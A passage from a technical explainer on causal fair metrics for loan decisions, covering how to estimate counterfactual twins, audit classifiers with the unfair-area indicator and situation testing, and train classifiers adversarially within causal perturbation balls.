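In an additive noise model, a feature V equals f(direct causes) + U, where U is noise. The altered income equation does not fit this form because it adds u_I for men and subtracts it for women. Once the analyst has the graph and assumes the noise is independent of the causes, f is the average of V given its direct causes, which a regression can estimate. Subtracting f from V gives U, and a person's twin has the same U.

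Ehyaei and colleagues mention two wider families in which counterfactuals are also identifiable. A location-scale model lets the causes change the spread of a feature as well as its average:

V = f(causes) + g(causes) × U, with g always positive.

A post-nonlinear model passes the sum through one more function, V = h(f(causes) + U), where h is invertible and the same for everyone. The analyst can undo h and subtract f(causes) to recover U. In all three families, a twin keeps the person's rank among people with the same causes, whereas the altered equation reverses that rank.

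The choice of family can change the twin's estimated income. Suppose women's incomes, for a given education, had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The man earns two units less than men with his education usually do, which is also two standard deviations. An additive model keeps the gap at two units and gives his twin an income of −2, while a location-scale model keeps it at two standard deviations and gives her −1. Data can help the analyst choose between these models by showing that the spreads differ, but cannot support the assumption that the twin has the same rank among women as the man has among men. An additive model would fit records from the altered equation perfectly, yet give the wrong twin to every man whose u_I was not 0.

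### Fitting the equations

The most direct route is to assume one of these families, fit the equations, and compute the distance from the fitted values. This needs a causal graph, which data may not supply. With linear equations and normal noise, for example, the bank's records fit equally well if income affects education:

I = 3G + w_I

E = −0.2G + 0.4I + w_E

The man's twin still has education 0 and income −2 under these equations, because the total effect of gender on each feature is the same. But the woman who shares his education and income is now |−2 − 1| + |0.8 − 0.6| = 3.2 away from him instead of 2. If the bank instead divides each exogenous variable by its standard deviation and takes the square root of the sum of squares, the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41 under both sets of equations. In linear models with normal noise, this distance does not depend on which way the arrow between education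 and income points.

Sampling error also distorts the estimated distance. With 200 men and 200 women, the estimated effect of gender on education has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. Any error in that effect becomes a false distance between twins, so this coefficient alone would put the man's true twin beyond the cut-off of 0.1 about one time in three. With 40,000 applicants, the standard error falls to 0.01.

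In their paper on robust training, Ehyaei and colleagues bound what such errors cost. Their method chooses the classifier with the smallest expected loss in the worst population within a transport distance δ of the data, where transport costs depend on the causal fair metric. The theorem compares a classifier trained on N records with an estimated metric to the best one possible under the true metric and population. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, its extra worst-case loss is at most

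(c₀ + c₁δ^(1−p) + c₃√log(2/ε)) / √N + c₂δ^(1−p) / N^η,

where p is the power to which the method raises distances when it computes transport costs. The first term comes from having a finite sample and the second from estimating the metric. If η is 1/2, both terms halve when the sample is four times as large. If η is 1/4, halving the second takes sixteen times as much data.

The theorem assumes the rate η without deriving it. The assumption is that, with probability 1 − ε, the estimated distance is within a constant times N^(−η) of the true distance for every pair of people at once. This is plausible for a correctly specified linear regression on bounded features, where η would be about 1/2, but it fails if the model family is wrong. Under the altered income equation, a bank that fits an additive model will keep placing the man at distance 4 from his true twin, however many records it collects.

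The constants are also large. c₀ is 96 times a measure of how varied the candidate predictors' losses are. At N = 10,000, it contributes 0.96 times that measure to the bound. For losses between 0 and 1, such a bound is not very informative unless the measure is well below 1. When p is above 1, a smaller δ loosens the bound further. For example, δ^(1−p) is 100 when p = 2 and δ = 0.01. The theorem is best read as a guarantee that the procedure eventually works if its assumptions hold. A bank could not use it to decide how many records to collect.

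### Learning from judged pairs

A bank that doesn't know the causal equations can ask people how similar pairs of applicants are and fit a distance to their answers. This avoids the impossibility result because the judges supply the missing information. For example, a judge who says the man is more similar to a woman with income −2 than to a woman with income 2 has in effect chosen between the two income equations.

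Ehyaei and colleagues train a neural network that turns each person's features into a few coordinates, and measure the distance between two people as the distance between their coordinates. Ideally the coordinates would be the non-sensitive exogenous variables, so the bank's network would need two coordinates. They try three kinds of judgement, each with its own loss.

- Exact distances: a judge gives a number for each pair. The Huber loss penalises small errors by their square and large ones in proportion to their size, so a few wild answers don't dominate.
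- Near or far: a judge says only whether a pair is within a cut-off. The loss for a near pair is its estimated distance d. For a far pair it is max(0, m − d), so the network is penalised only if it puts them closer than a margin m.
- Triplets: a judge says which of two people is closer to a third. If B is closer to A than C is, the loss is max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m).

Suppose the network starts by computing the ordinary distance, which puts the man 4 from his twin and 0 from the woman with the same education and income. A judge who knows the causal fair distance says the twin is near and the woman is far. With m = 0.1, the near-or-far loss is 4 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. With m = 0, the value used for triplets in the experiments, the triplet loss is 4 − 0 = 4. All three losses fall to zero once the network learns the causal fair distance. But a triplet loss with no margin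 is also zero for a network that maps everyone to the same point.

The experiments used the Adult income data, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and two synthetic datasets, with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned distance correctly placed inside or outside the cut-off. In the "known" condition the network had the right number of coordinates and the right way of combining them. In the "unknown" condition it had neither, and used half as many coordinates as there were features.

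| Judgements | Accuracy, known space | Accuracy, unknown space | Average error in the distance, known space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 0.983 | 0.882 | 0.016 |
| Near or far | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.192 |
| Triplets | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.351 |

Knowing the space helped most when the judgements were exact distances. For the other two kinds of judgement, the average error was about as large as the wider cut-off, or larger. Those networks learned something about which people are near each other but not how far apart they are, so a bank should not put their output into the Lipschitz condition. The near-or-far network wrongly counted about 15.5 per cent of pairs as near and almost none as far, probably because its loss pulls every near pair towards distance zero. This kind of error is safer for fairness than the opposite kind, because it leads a bank to treat too many people alike.

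A penalty for correlated coordinates raised accuracy on triplets from 0.669 to 0.763 and made almost no difference elsewhere. The penalty may stop the network from mapping everyone to the same point. Ehyaei and colleagues also recommend deeper networks for triplets, but their average accuracy was lower with fourteen layers (0.543) than with five (0.642).

The biggest limitation is that no person judged any of these pairs. The researchers assumed a causal model for each dataset, including the two real ones, and used the causal fair distance computed from it to produce the labels. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover a formula from perfectly consistent labels. Loan officers would contradict themselves and each other, and might share the biases that the distance is meant to remove. The researchers also generated 10,000 samples for each model, which would take one person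 about four working weeks to judge at a minute each. They acknowledge the lack of real data and hope that somebody will collect it.

Ilvento's work on learning a fairness metric assumes a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit bias, and asks for as few judgements as possible. The arbiter compares everyone with a few representative people. If x and y are at distances 2 and 0.5 from a representative, the triangle inequality implies that they are at least 1.5 apart, and the method uses that lower bound as the distance. Ilvento calls the result a submetric because, apart from small errors, it never overstates the true distance. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the submetric therefore also satisfies it under the true metric. The submetric can be too strict. If the man is the only representative, a person whose u_E is one unit higher than his and a person whose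 u_I is one unit higher are both at distance 1 from him, so the submetric puts them at distance 0 from each other when their true distance is 2. Using more representatives reduces the problem. Ehyaei and colleagues object that the method does not address sensitive attributes, and nothing in it requires the arbiter to put twins together.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) build that requirement in by assuming that sensitive attributes act along certain directions in some space and making the distance ignore those directions. In the bank's model, going from woman to man adds 1 to gender, 1 to education and 3 to income. Ignoring that direction leaves E − G and I − 3G, and any distance based on these two is 0 between twins. The space has to include gender. If it contains only education and income, ignoring the direction (1, 3) leaves just 3E − I, the score the bank was left with when it could not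 use gender. The man would then be at distance 0 from a man a full standard deviation above him in both u_E and u_I. The method also needs gender to shift everyone in the same direction, which is true of this linear example but not of causal models in general. Ehyaei and colleagues add that the method takes the map into the space as given, and that Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain how the space relates to a causal model.

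### Hidden common causes

A bank that trusts its graph may still have missed something, such as family wealth that affects both education and income. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much this could matter in additive noise models. The analyst

1. fits the guessed model and trains a predictor on its residuals, which is counterfactually fair if the guess is right;
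2. fits a second model with the same arrows, but with a correlation between the exogenous variables;
3. computes each person's twin in the second model;
4. runs the predictor on the person and on that twin, and averages the squared difference.

Repeating this for stronger correlations shows how quickly the fairness guarantee weakens. Domain experts then have to judge how strong a correlation is plausible, because this cannot be determined from the data.

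Suppose u_E and u_I have a correlation of 0.6. To match the same records, the effect of a unit of education on income must fall from 2 to 1.25, and the direct effect of being a man must rise from 1 to 1.75. The man's full twin does not change, because gender still adds 1 to education and 1.75 + 1.25 = 3 to income. But if a regulator accepts the effect on education, his path-specific twin now has an income of 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 instead of 0. The woman with his education and income is now 2.75 away from him instead of 2. So in a linear model, a hidden cause shared by education and income is harmless if only full twins matter. A hidden link between gender and either feature would be much worse, because the gap between the groups would no longer measure the effect of gender.

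With nonlinear equations, the full twins can change too. Kilbertus and colleagues fitted polynomials to the law-school data, allowing a hidden cause of grades and test scores, and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work. In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly once they allowed a little correlation, levelled off, and rose again at the end of the range. They suspect the first rise reflects a slightly misspecified model. At every correlation tested, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than predictors trained on all the features, with or without race. The scores aren't quite comparable, though, because the researchers measured the fair predictor's unfairness between twins, and the other two predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's.

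With two features, the method finds the worst case for a given cap on the correlation. With more than two, it uses a gradient search, which could stop at a case that is not the worst.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, drop the assumption of additive noise and estimate a range instead of a single answer. Their method works on categorical data, where a hidden variable needs only finitely many values (at most 17 for four yes-or-no features) to reproduce every possible set of observations together with the counterfactual quantity of interest. The method repeatedly samples hidden variables and equations that are consistent with the data, computes the counterfactual quantity for each sample, and reports the middle 95 per cent of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true values of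 all three effects tested.

On the COMPAS data, some intervals were wide. For a woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being a man would have raised the probability of a high risk score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two, it would have lowered the probability by between 2 and 41 points. The interval for race was much narrower, at 23 to 28 points, but it measures a gap that the method attributes entirely to hidden common causes. The graph that Rho and colleagues inferred has no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS automatically passes the test of counterfactual fairness by race. They argue that the gap should still count as unfair. The result also shows how much a verdict on fairness can depend on the graph, even when the equations are left unspecified.

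These intervals describe the effect of an attribute on a score. Nobody seems to have computed similar ones for a causal fair metric, and they could be uncomfortably wide. For example, a bank that accepted both income equations as possible could say only that the distance between the man and the woman with education 0 and income −2 is either 0 or 4. The 95 per cent level also calls for caution, because when the data cannot determine a quantity, the share of samples on either side of a value depends partly on how the method samples models, and more data will not remove that dependence.

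### Matching men with women

Another approach defines twins by matching the two groups directly. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal transport, which pairs men with women as the earthmover distance does, but minimizes the average squared distance within pairs. In a dataset of 247 men and 260 women, the method matched a man of 80 kg and 190 cm with a woman of 59 kg and 177 cm.

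They prove that these matches are the causal twins if the model is linear with additive noise, no variable in the model or hidden outside it causes both the attribute and the features, and the features have smooth distributions with finite variances. The bank's example meets these conditions, so the matching pairs every man with his causal twin. The bank can calculate her education and income by subtracting the gap between the group averages for each feature from his values.

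Optimal transport can fail to match people with their causal twins when gender changes the slope of an equation. Suppose a unit of education adds two units to men's income but only one to women's. The man's causal twin still has education 0 and income −2, but optimal transport matches him with a woman who has education of about 0.49 and income of about −1.46, because small changes to both features add up to less change overall. This match would also change if the bank measured income in different units. According to De Lara and colleagues, for the transport match to be the causal twin, the map from people to their causal twins must be the gradient of a convex function. Such a gradient is a many-variable version of a function that never decreases. The altered income equation fails this condition. Optimal transport therefore doesn't solve the impossibility problem, because the rule it uses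 to pick an answer is sometimes wrong.

A misspecified causal model can produce impossible counterfactuals. On the law-school data, a linear model gave some counterfactual students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. Matching avoids this because it has to reproduce the distribution of real students, although it gave poor matches for unusual ones. It also takes more computation as the number of groups grows. Five racial groups, for example, would need ten separate matchings.

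With transport, any predictor that gives matched people the same result satisfies demographic parity. This holds without causal assumptions, even if the matches are not causal twins. However, De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, *some* matching makes it look counterfactually fair. A firm with such a classifier can therefore always pass if it may choose the matching after training, much as in Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, so a regulator should fix the matching rule before the classifier is trained.

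A bank can use matching to define a distance by replacing each woman with her matched man, as it could with her male twin, and then comparing men with men.

### Fair predictions without a distance

Some methods skip the distance and aim directly for predictions that don't depend on the sensitive attribute. Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, train a network to summarise each person's features. One predictor sees only the summary and another also sees the sensitive attribute, and the network learns to make the second no better than the first. A model can meet this objective without treating twins alike. If loan repayment depends only on education and income, gender doesn't improve predictions from a summary that copies both. A score of E + I then meets the training objective perfectly but gives the man 2 and his twin −2.

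In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) generated about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a binary sensitive attribute. They used each model to produce a biased dataset, then removed the attribute's outgoing arrows to produce a set of fair outcomes. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. The trained transformer can make these predictions for a new dataset without a causal graph or further training, provided the sensitive column is marked.

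On 600 synthetic datasets, FairPFN was Pareto-optimal 40 per cent of the time, meaning that no competing method beat it on accuracy or fairness without doing worse on the other. Some of those competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On the law-school and Adult data, the average effect of the sensitive attribute on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. Individual effects can cancel out in an average, but the largest difference between the predictions for a person and their twin was also below 0.05 on the law-school data. On Adult it was below 0.2, which could easily change a loan decision. Robertson and colleagues computed these twins from assumed causal graphs, so the real-data results depend on how accurate those graphs are.

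No theorem shows that FairPFN's predictions are fair. Its estimate of the causal model that produced the data depends on the kinds of model it was trained on. When another variable in the data causes the sensitive attribute, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier. Its errors were largest on datasets with fewer than 250 records. It handles only one sensitive attribute at a time, and when it removed the effect of race from the law-school predictions, they became more strongly correlated with sex.

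### Choosing by what the bank has

A bank that trusts its causal graph should fit the equations, starting with an additive or location-scale model, and then check how much the distances change under a plausible amount of hidden correlation. Someone still has to defend the assumption that people keep their rank when their gender changes. The bank also needs far less human judgement than the metric-learning experiments suggest, because judges only have to settle the weights on u_E and u_I.

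An organization with expert judges but no causal graph should ask for numerical distances where the judges can give them. It should include many pairs of a man and a woman, because no equation will ensure that counterfactual twins are close to each other. It should also hold back some pairs to test the learned distance, and have several judges rate the same pairs to measure how much they disagree. Changing the loss function won't fix disagreements larger than the cut-off.

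A bank that has only data cannot learn who anyone's counterfactual twin is. It can instead publish a policy of matching people by optimal transport, with demographic parity as the guarantee. If it needs predictions rather than a distance, FairPFN is worth trying when the protected attribute is binary and nothing else in the data causes it.

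## Measuring how often a classifier breaks the standard

A bank that has a causal fair metric can use it to check its loan decisions. Yes-or-no decisions based on continuous features almost always treat some pairs of applicants who are close under the metric differently, so the check has to count how many people this affects.

Ehyaei and colleagues do this with the unfair area, which is the set of people for whom somebody within a given causal fair distance gets a different label. For a classifier h and a radius Δ,

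A_Δ = {v : h(v′) ≠ h(v) for some v′ in B_Δ(v)},

where B_Δ(v) is the protected causal perturbation ball around v. The unfair area indicator is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population is in this set.

A person can be in the unfair area even at radius zero if their own twin gets a different label, because twins are at distance zero. At any larger radius, a near neighbour getting a different label can also put them there. A bank can eliminate every disagreement between twins, but with yes-or-no decisions it can only reduce those between near neighbours.

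### The unfair area of two rules

Suppose u_E and u_I are independent standard normal variables, and let T = 3u_E + u_I. Then T is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.16. A person and their twin have the same T. In the bank's model, E + I = 4G + T, so E + I − 4G = T.

If the bank approves applicants when E + I ≥ 0, it approves men with T ≥ −4 and women with T ≥ 0. Twins therefore get different answers when T is between −4 and 0. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the indicator at radius 0 is

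Φ(0) − Φ(−4/3.16) = 0.500 − 0.103 = 0.397.

Now take a radius of 0.05, using the distance that adds up the absolute differences in u_E and u_I. Putting the whole 0.05 into u_E changes T by 0.15, which is the largest change possible. The unfair area therefore runs from T = −4.15 to T = 0.15, and the indicator is

Φ(0.15/3.16) − Φ(−4.15/3.16) = 0.519 − 0.095 = 0.424.

If the bank approves when E + I − 4G ≥ 0, the cut-off is T = 0 for both men and women. Twins always get the same decision, so the indicator at radius 0 is zero. At radius 0.05, the unfair area contains only people with T between −0.15 and 0.15, who make up 2 × (0.519 − 0.500) = 0.038 of the population.

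| Approve if | Radius 0 | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E + I ≥ 0 | 39.7% | 40.3% | 42.4% | 64.1% |
| E + I − 4G ≥ 0 | 0% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 36.5% |
| 3E − I ≥ 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 27.6% |

The man with education 1 and income 1 has T = −2. Under the first rule, he is in the unfair area at every radius because the bank approves him and rejects his twin. Under the second rule, the bank rejects both, and the nearest person it approves has a u_E two-thirds of a unit higher, so he enters the unfair area only when the radius reaches 0.67.

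The bank has wronged fewer than 40 per cent of its applicants, because the indicator counts both members of each pair of twins. If half the applicants are men, about 20 per cent of all applicants are women the bank rejects but would have approved as men. Another 20 per cent are men it approves but would have rejected as women.

### The shape of the unfair area

On a chart of education against income, the first rule's boundary is the line E + I = 0 for both genders. The people whose twins get a different answer are men just above this line, with E + I between 0 and 4, and women just below it, with E + I between −4 and 0.

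Ehyaei and colleagues prove that this happens for any linear causal model and linear classifier with one binary sensitive attribute and continuous other features. The width of each strip is

|w · F₁| / ‖w‖\*.

Here w = (0, 1, 1) holds the classifier's weights on gender, education and income, and F₁ = (1, 1, 3) holds the total effect of gender on each of them. Their dot product is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. The denominator is a dual norm, which is the most the score can change when the features move a distance of 1. If we measure distance by adding the absolute changes in the features, the dual norm is the largest weight, 1, and the strip is 4 wide. If we measure straight-line distance, the dual norm is √2 and the strip is 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 wide.

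A positive radius Δ adds a border to both edges of each strip. The border's width is Δ times the largest score change per unit change in the non-sensitive exogenous variables, again divided by ‖w‖\*. One unit of u_E adds 3 to the score and one unit of u_I adds 1, so with absolute changes the border is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 wide.

When w · F₁ = 0, as with the weights (−4, 1, 1), there are no strips, only borders. The borders contain more people when the score is more sensitive and when more people are close to the cut-off. The rule based on 3E − I breaks the standard less often than the one based on E + I − 4G, partly because its score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance instead of 3. This is not a reason to prefer the 3E − I rule, because it counts income against an applicant.

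### Running the audit

Neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers have no such formula, so the auditor has to search. An audit could go as follows.

1. Convert each person's features to semi-latent coordinates and compute their twins. If there are several sensitive attributes, use every combination of their values.
2. Run the classifier on each person and their twins. The share of people with any disagreement is the indicator at radius zero.
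3. Search the ball for somebody who gets a different answer, by making small changes to the non-sensitive exogenous variables of the person and of each twin.
4. Count the people for whom the search succeeds, and repeat for several radii.

Ehyaei and colleagues report results for radii of 0, 0.01 and 0.05. They also repeat the search without changing the sensitive attribute, to measure how many people would get a different decision after a small change alone. For the rule E + I ≥ 0, this share is 2.7 per cent at radius 0.05, while the share for twins at radius 0 is 39.7 per cent, so nearly all of the problem comes from gender. Some people count towards both shares, because a woman just below the cut-off has both an approved twin and approved female neighbours.

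The search has to cover people near each twin as well as people near the original person. For example, a man with u_E = 0 and u_I = 0.1 scores 4.1, and his twin scores 0.1. The bank approves both of them, along with every man within 0.05 of him. But it rejects a woman whose u_E is 0.05 lower than his twin's, because her score is −0.05. An auditor who computed the man's twin and then varied only the man's own features would miss this rejection.

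An incomplete search makes the classifier look better than it is. If an auditor of the rule E + I − 4G ≥ 0 varied only u_I, the score would move by at most 0.05, and the auditor would find 1.3 per cent of people in the unfair area instead of 3.8 per cent. Trying random points in the ball can also understate the unfair area, because most of them fall short of the worst case. Sampling error matters less. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for an indicator of 40 per cent and 0.6 points for one of 4 per cent.

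### Flipping labels

A bank can remove all disagreements between twins without retraining its classifier. Ehyaei and colleagues propose approving everyone whom the classifier rejects but whose twin it approves. Because the twin of a person's twin is that person, each new approval takes two people out of the unfair area. If the newly approved people make up a share p of the population and their twins a share q, the indicator at radius zero falls by p + q.

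In the example, these are the women with T between −4 and 0, who make up about 20 per cent of all applicants if half are women. Flipping the decisions for all of them reduces the indicator from 39.7 per cent to zero, and flipping the decisions for a random half reduces it to about 20 per cent. The bank could instead flip decisions in the other direction, by rejecting the men with T between −4 and 0. Ehyaei and colleagues note that both directions work equally well for counterfactual fairness, although people often prefer one.

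If the bank approves the women, it approves 90 per cent of each gender, but if it rejects the men, it approves only 50 per cent of each. Rejecting the men gives exactly the rule E + I − 4G ≥ 0. Either way, the bank must know an applicant's gender to decide whether to flip the decision, so this repair has the same legal problem as a score that subtracts points from men.

Flipping can't remove the disagreements between near neighbours. After the bank has flipped the men, people with T just below 0 still have approved neighbours. If the bank then approves everybody with T between −0.15 and 0, the cut-off moves to −0.15, and people with T between −0.30 and −0.15 are in the same position as the people it has just helped. Repeating this would remove the disagreements only when the bank had approved everyone. Flipping can at best move the cut-off to where there are fewer people. For example, approving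 the women instead of rejecting the men puts the cut-off at T = −4, which leaves 1.7 per cent in the unfair area at radius 0.05 instead of 3.8 per cent. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore change how the classifier learns.

### What an audit with an ordinary distance detects

If the bank ran the same audit with the ordinary distance on education and income, the results would be almost the reverse.

| Approve if | Causal, radius 0 | Causal, radius 0.05 | Ordinary, radius 0 | Ordinary, radius 0.05 |
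|---|---|---|---|---|
| E + I ≥ 0 | 39.7% | 42.4% | 0% | 0.9% |
| E + I − 4G ≥ 0 | 0% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 40.6% |

The rule E + I ≥ 0 passes the ordinary audit at radius 0 because it doesn't use gender, so two people with the same education and income get the same decision. The rule E + I − 4G ≥ 0 fails because it rejects a man and approves a woman whenever E + I is between 0 and 4 for both.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim explain what such an audit measures. Suppose the distance ignores the sensitive attribute X. Two people who differ only in X are then at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition requires

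P(y | x₁, z, w) = P(y | x₀, z, w) for all z and w,

where y is the decision, z stands for features correlated with X but not caused by it, and w for features that X affects. The difference between the two sides is the direct effect of X on the decision, with everything else held fixed, provided that the decision has no hidden common cause with the other variables. Under that assumption, individual fairness with an ordinary distance rules out a direct effect. It places no limit on effects through w, such as the effect of gender through education, because it compares only people who have the same w.

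Two imaginary firms show why the assumption is necessary. Each gives candidates an aptitude test and then a hiring score, and an auditor measures the distance between candidates by the difference in their test results. In firm A, being a man adds one point to the hiring score, but an unrecorded factor related to age takes one point off the same people's scores. Men and women with the same test result get the same score on average, so firm A passes even though it discriminates directly. In firm B, the unrecorded factor affects the test result instead, and preparation affects both the test result and the hiring score. Firm B doesn't use sex to score candidates, but men and women with the same test result get different scores on average, so it fails.

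Plečko and Bareinboim also consider requiring the groups to be close under the ordinary distance, as Dwork and colleagues did to bound the gap in approval rates. If the distance uses every feature and the earthmover distance between men and women is zero, gender must be independent of education and income. The bank cannot make this true by changing its decision rule, and the requirement also rules out differences that a regulator accepts.

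Other simple tests have the same limitation. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that flipping an applicant's gender in the Berkeley admissions data while keeping the department fixed measures only the direct effect. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) measures individual fairness by dividing the difference in premium between each customer and their nearest neighbour by the distance between them, and taking the 95th percentile of these ratios. This is sensible for prices, which have no yes-or-no labels to compare, but the distance is an ordinary one. The paper measures counterfactual fairness separately, by grouping customers with similar recorded features and comparing men's and women's average premiums within each group. This also compares men and women with similar records, so it seems likely to miss most of gender's effect through those records.

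### Situation testing

An auditor who has only a record of past decisions can't test how the bank would have treated a hypothetical neighbour. Situation testing uses real neighbours instead. It began as a legal method in which pairs of people who are alike except for, say, their race apply for the same job or flat. The version for datasets compares the rejection rates of the k people most similar to a complainant inside the protected group and the k most similar outside it.

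The result depends on the distance used. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes how Luong, Ruggieri and Turini defined a distance for this purpose, and how Lenders and Calders later learned its weights from data. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016), by Zhang, Wu and Wu, uses a causal graph to choose similar people, accounting for how much each feature affects the decision. It reports good accuracy and speed on a real dataset.

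Their distance uses the causal model to find which features matter to the decision, so a difference in an irrelevant hobby doesn't count. Unlike a causal fair metric, it does not subtract gender's contribution to the relevant features. Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, therefore list their work on individuals under direct discrimination.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing*, by Alvarez and Ruggieri, instead compares the k women nearest to a complainant with the k men nearest to her male twin. If the bank rejected a larger share of the women, her case counts as potential discrimination. The distance is an ordinary one that divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. In a linear model like the bank's, comparing a woman with men in this way has the same effect as using a causal fair metric that replaces her with her male twin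 and then applies an ordinary distance.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the method on 5,000 simulated loan applications, in which being a woman lowers salary and savings, and on the law-school data, with an admission rule they invented. The table shows how many potential cases they found with k = 15 and k = 250, and how many people the rule rejects even though it accepts their twins.

| Data and protected group | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Rejected, but twin accepted |
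|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 1,712 women | 55 to 204 | 288 to 534 | 376 |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 33 to 78 | 256 to 503 | 231 |
| Law school, women | 77 to 484 | 78 to 493 | 56 |

The loan data show why ordinary situation testing finds fewer cases. For the women whom only the counterfactual version flagged at k = 15, the typical comparison group of women earned about $86,000, and the bank rejected 92 per cent of them. The ordinary method compared them with men who earned about $86,000, and the bank rejected 99 per cent of those men. The counterfactual version used men near the women's twins, who earned about $97,000, and the bank rejected 5 per cent of those men.

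The two methods give nearly the same results for women in the law-school data. This is consistent with Kusner and colleagues' model of the same survey, in which sex had little effect on marks. A woman's twin then has nearly the same marks as she does, so both searches find mostly the same men.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tried adding each woman and her twin to the two groups. At k = 15, this raised the number of loan cases from 288 to 420. These are all 376 women whose twins would have done better, plus 44 who got the same answer as their twins. In a typical case among these 44, the bank accepted both the woman and her twin, but rejected about a third of the women near her and none of the men near her twin. Alvarez and Ruggieri count such cases as potential discrimination, but it seems more natural to treat them as a warning about the neighbours, since the woman herself got the loan.

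Combining attributes can matter more than the choice between these methods. With k = 15, only 8 of roughly 1,800 non-white women in the law-school data were flagged by both of the separate tests for race and sex. When Alvarez and Ruggieri treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute, they found 130 cases.

The number of neighbours k plays the same role as the radius in the unfair area, but a fixed k can cover very different distances. Where the data are sparse, the nearest 15 people may not be similar at all. As k grows, the comparison approaches the difference in rejection rates between all women and all men, which is the same for every complainant. With no tolerance for differences, the method would then flag either every woman or none. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that a maximum distance can be added, which would help.

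Their confidence intervals can also be too narrow. For one applicant, the bank rejected everyone in her group and nobody in her twin's, and the reported interval for the difference runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The usual formula gives an interval of zero width whenever both rejection rates are 0 or 1, but sixteen people in each group are too few to justify that much certainty.

### How an audit can mislead

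Every number in a causal audit depends on the causal model. If being a man directly adds 0.5 to income instead of 1, the rule E + I − 4G ≥ 0 subtracts too much from men, and the indicator at radius 0 is 6 per cent instead of zero. The bank could discover this error with enough data, but not the altered income equation from the previous section, in which u_I raises men's incomes and lowers women's. Under that equation, a man's adjusted score is 3u_E + u_I and his twin's is 3u_E − u_I. The two scores have a correlation of 0.8, and their signs differ with probability arccos(0.8)/π ≈ 0.20. The same rule applied to the same records therefore has an indicator of 0 per cent under one model and 20 per cent under the other.

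Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the same problem arises whenever the sensitive attribute affects the decision through another feature, even if the auditor knows the whole causal graph. An auditor should therefore report the indicator under every causal model the experts consider plausible.

A bank can also make its classifier look fairer by choosing a small radius. The rule E + I − 4G ≥ 0 has 0.8 per cent of people in its unfair area at radius 0.01 and 36.5 per cent at radius 0.5. Changing the weights in the distance has a similar effect. If u_E has three times the weight of u_I, a radius of 0.05 allows the score to change by only 0.05, and the indicator falls from 3.8 to 1.3 per cent. Neither choice affects the indicator at radius 0. For other radii, a regulator could fix the distance and the radii before the audit and ask for results at every radius.

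Finally, a bank that rejects everybody gets a perfect result at every radius, and a very selective rule can score nearly as well while being badly biased. Suppose the bank keeps the unadjusted score and approves only people with E + I ≥ 10. It approves 2.9 per cent of men and 0.08 per cent of women. Its indicator at radius 0 falls from 39.7 per cent to 2.8 per cent, because most people and their twins are both rejected. But 97 per cent of the men it approves would have been rejected as women. An audit of a selective lender or university should therefore report the share of approved applicants whose twins the classifier rejects, as well as the indicator for all applicants.

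## Training a classifier to respect the distance

If a bank wants fewer applicants to have near neighbours who get a different answer, it has to change how its classifier learns. Ordinary training picks the classifier with the smallest average loss on past records. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome.

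Suppose the bank converts the score E + I into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The man with education 1 and income 1 scores 2, so his probability is 0.88, and if he repays, his loss is 0.13. Ordinary training looks no further than this. Fair training looks at everybody within a causal fair distance Δ of him and uses the worst loss it finds there:

minimise over classifiers h: the average over records (v, y) of max ℓ(h(w), y), with w anywhere in the ball B_Δ(v).

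Here ℓ is the loss and y the recorded outcome. With Δ = 0.05, the worst loss in the man's ball is that of a woman whose u_E is 0.05 lower than his twin's. She scores −2.15, and her loss is 2.26. To reduce that loss, the classifier has to treat twins more similarly. This is adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial attacks, except that the attacker searches the causal ball.

### The CAPIFY penalty

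The direct method is to search each ball during training for the person with the highest loss, usually by following the loss gradient. Ehyaei and colleagues tried this in their paper on causal adversarial perturbations, but their main proposal, CAPIFY, replaces the search with a penalty that bounds its result. The derivation has four steps.

1. The ball consists of one piece around each twin, so the worst loss in the ball is the worst over the twins v̈_s of the worst loss near each one.
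2. Near a twin, the loss is at most its value at the twin, plus the change that a straight-line approximation predicts, plus an error term γ. This γ is the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation within distance Δ.
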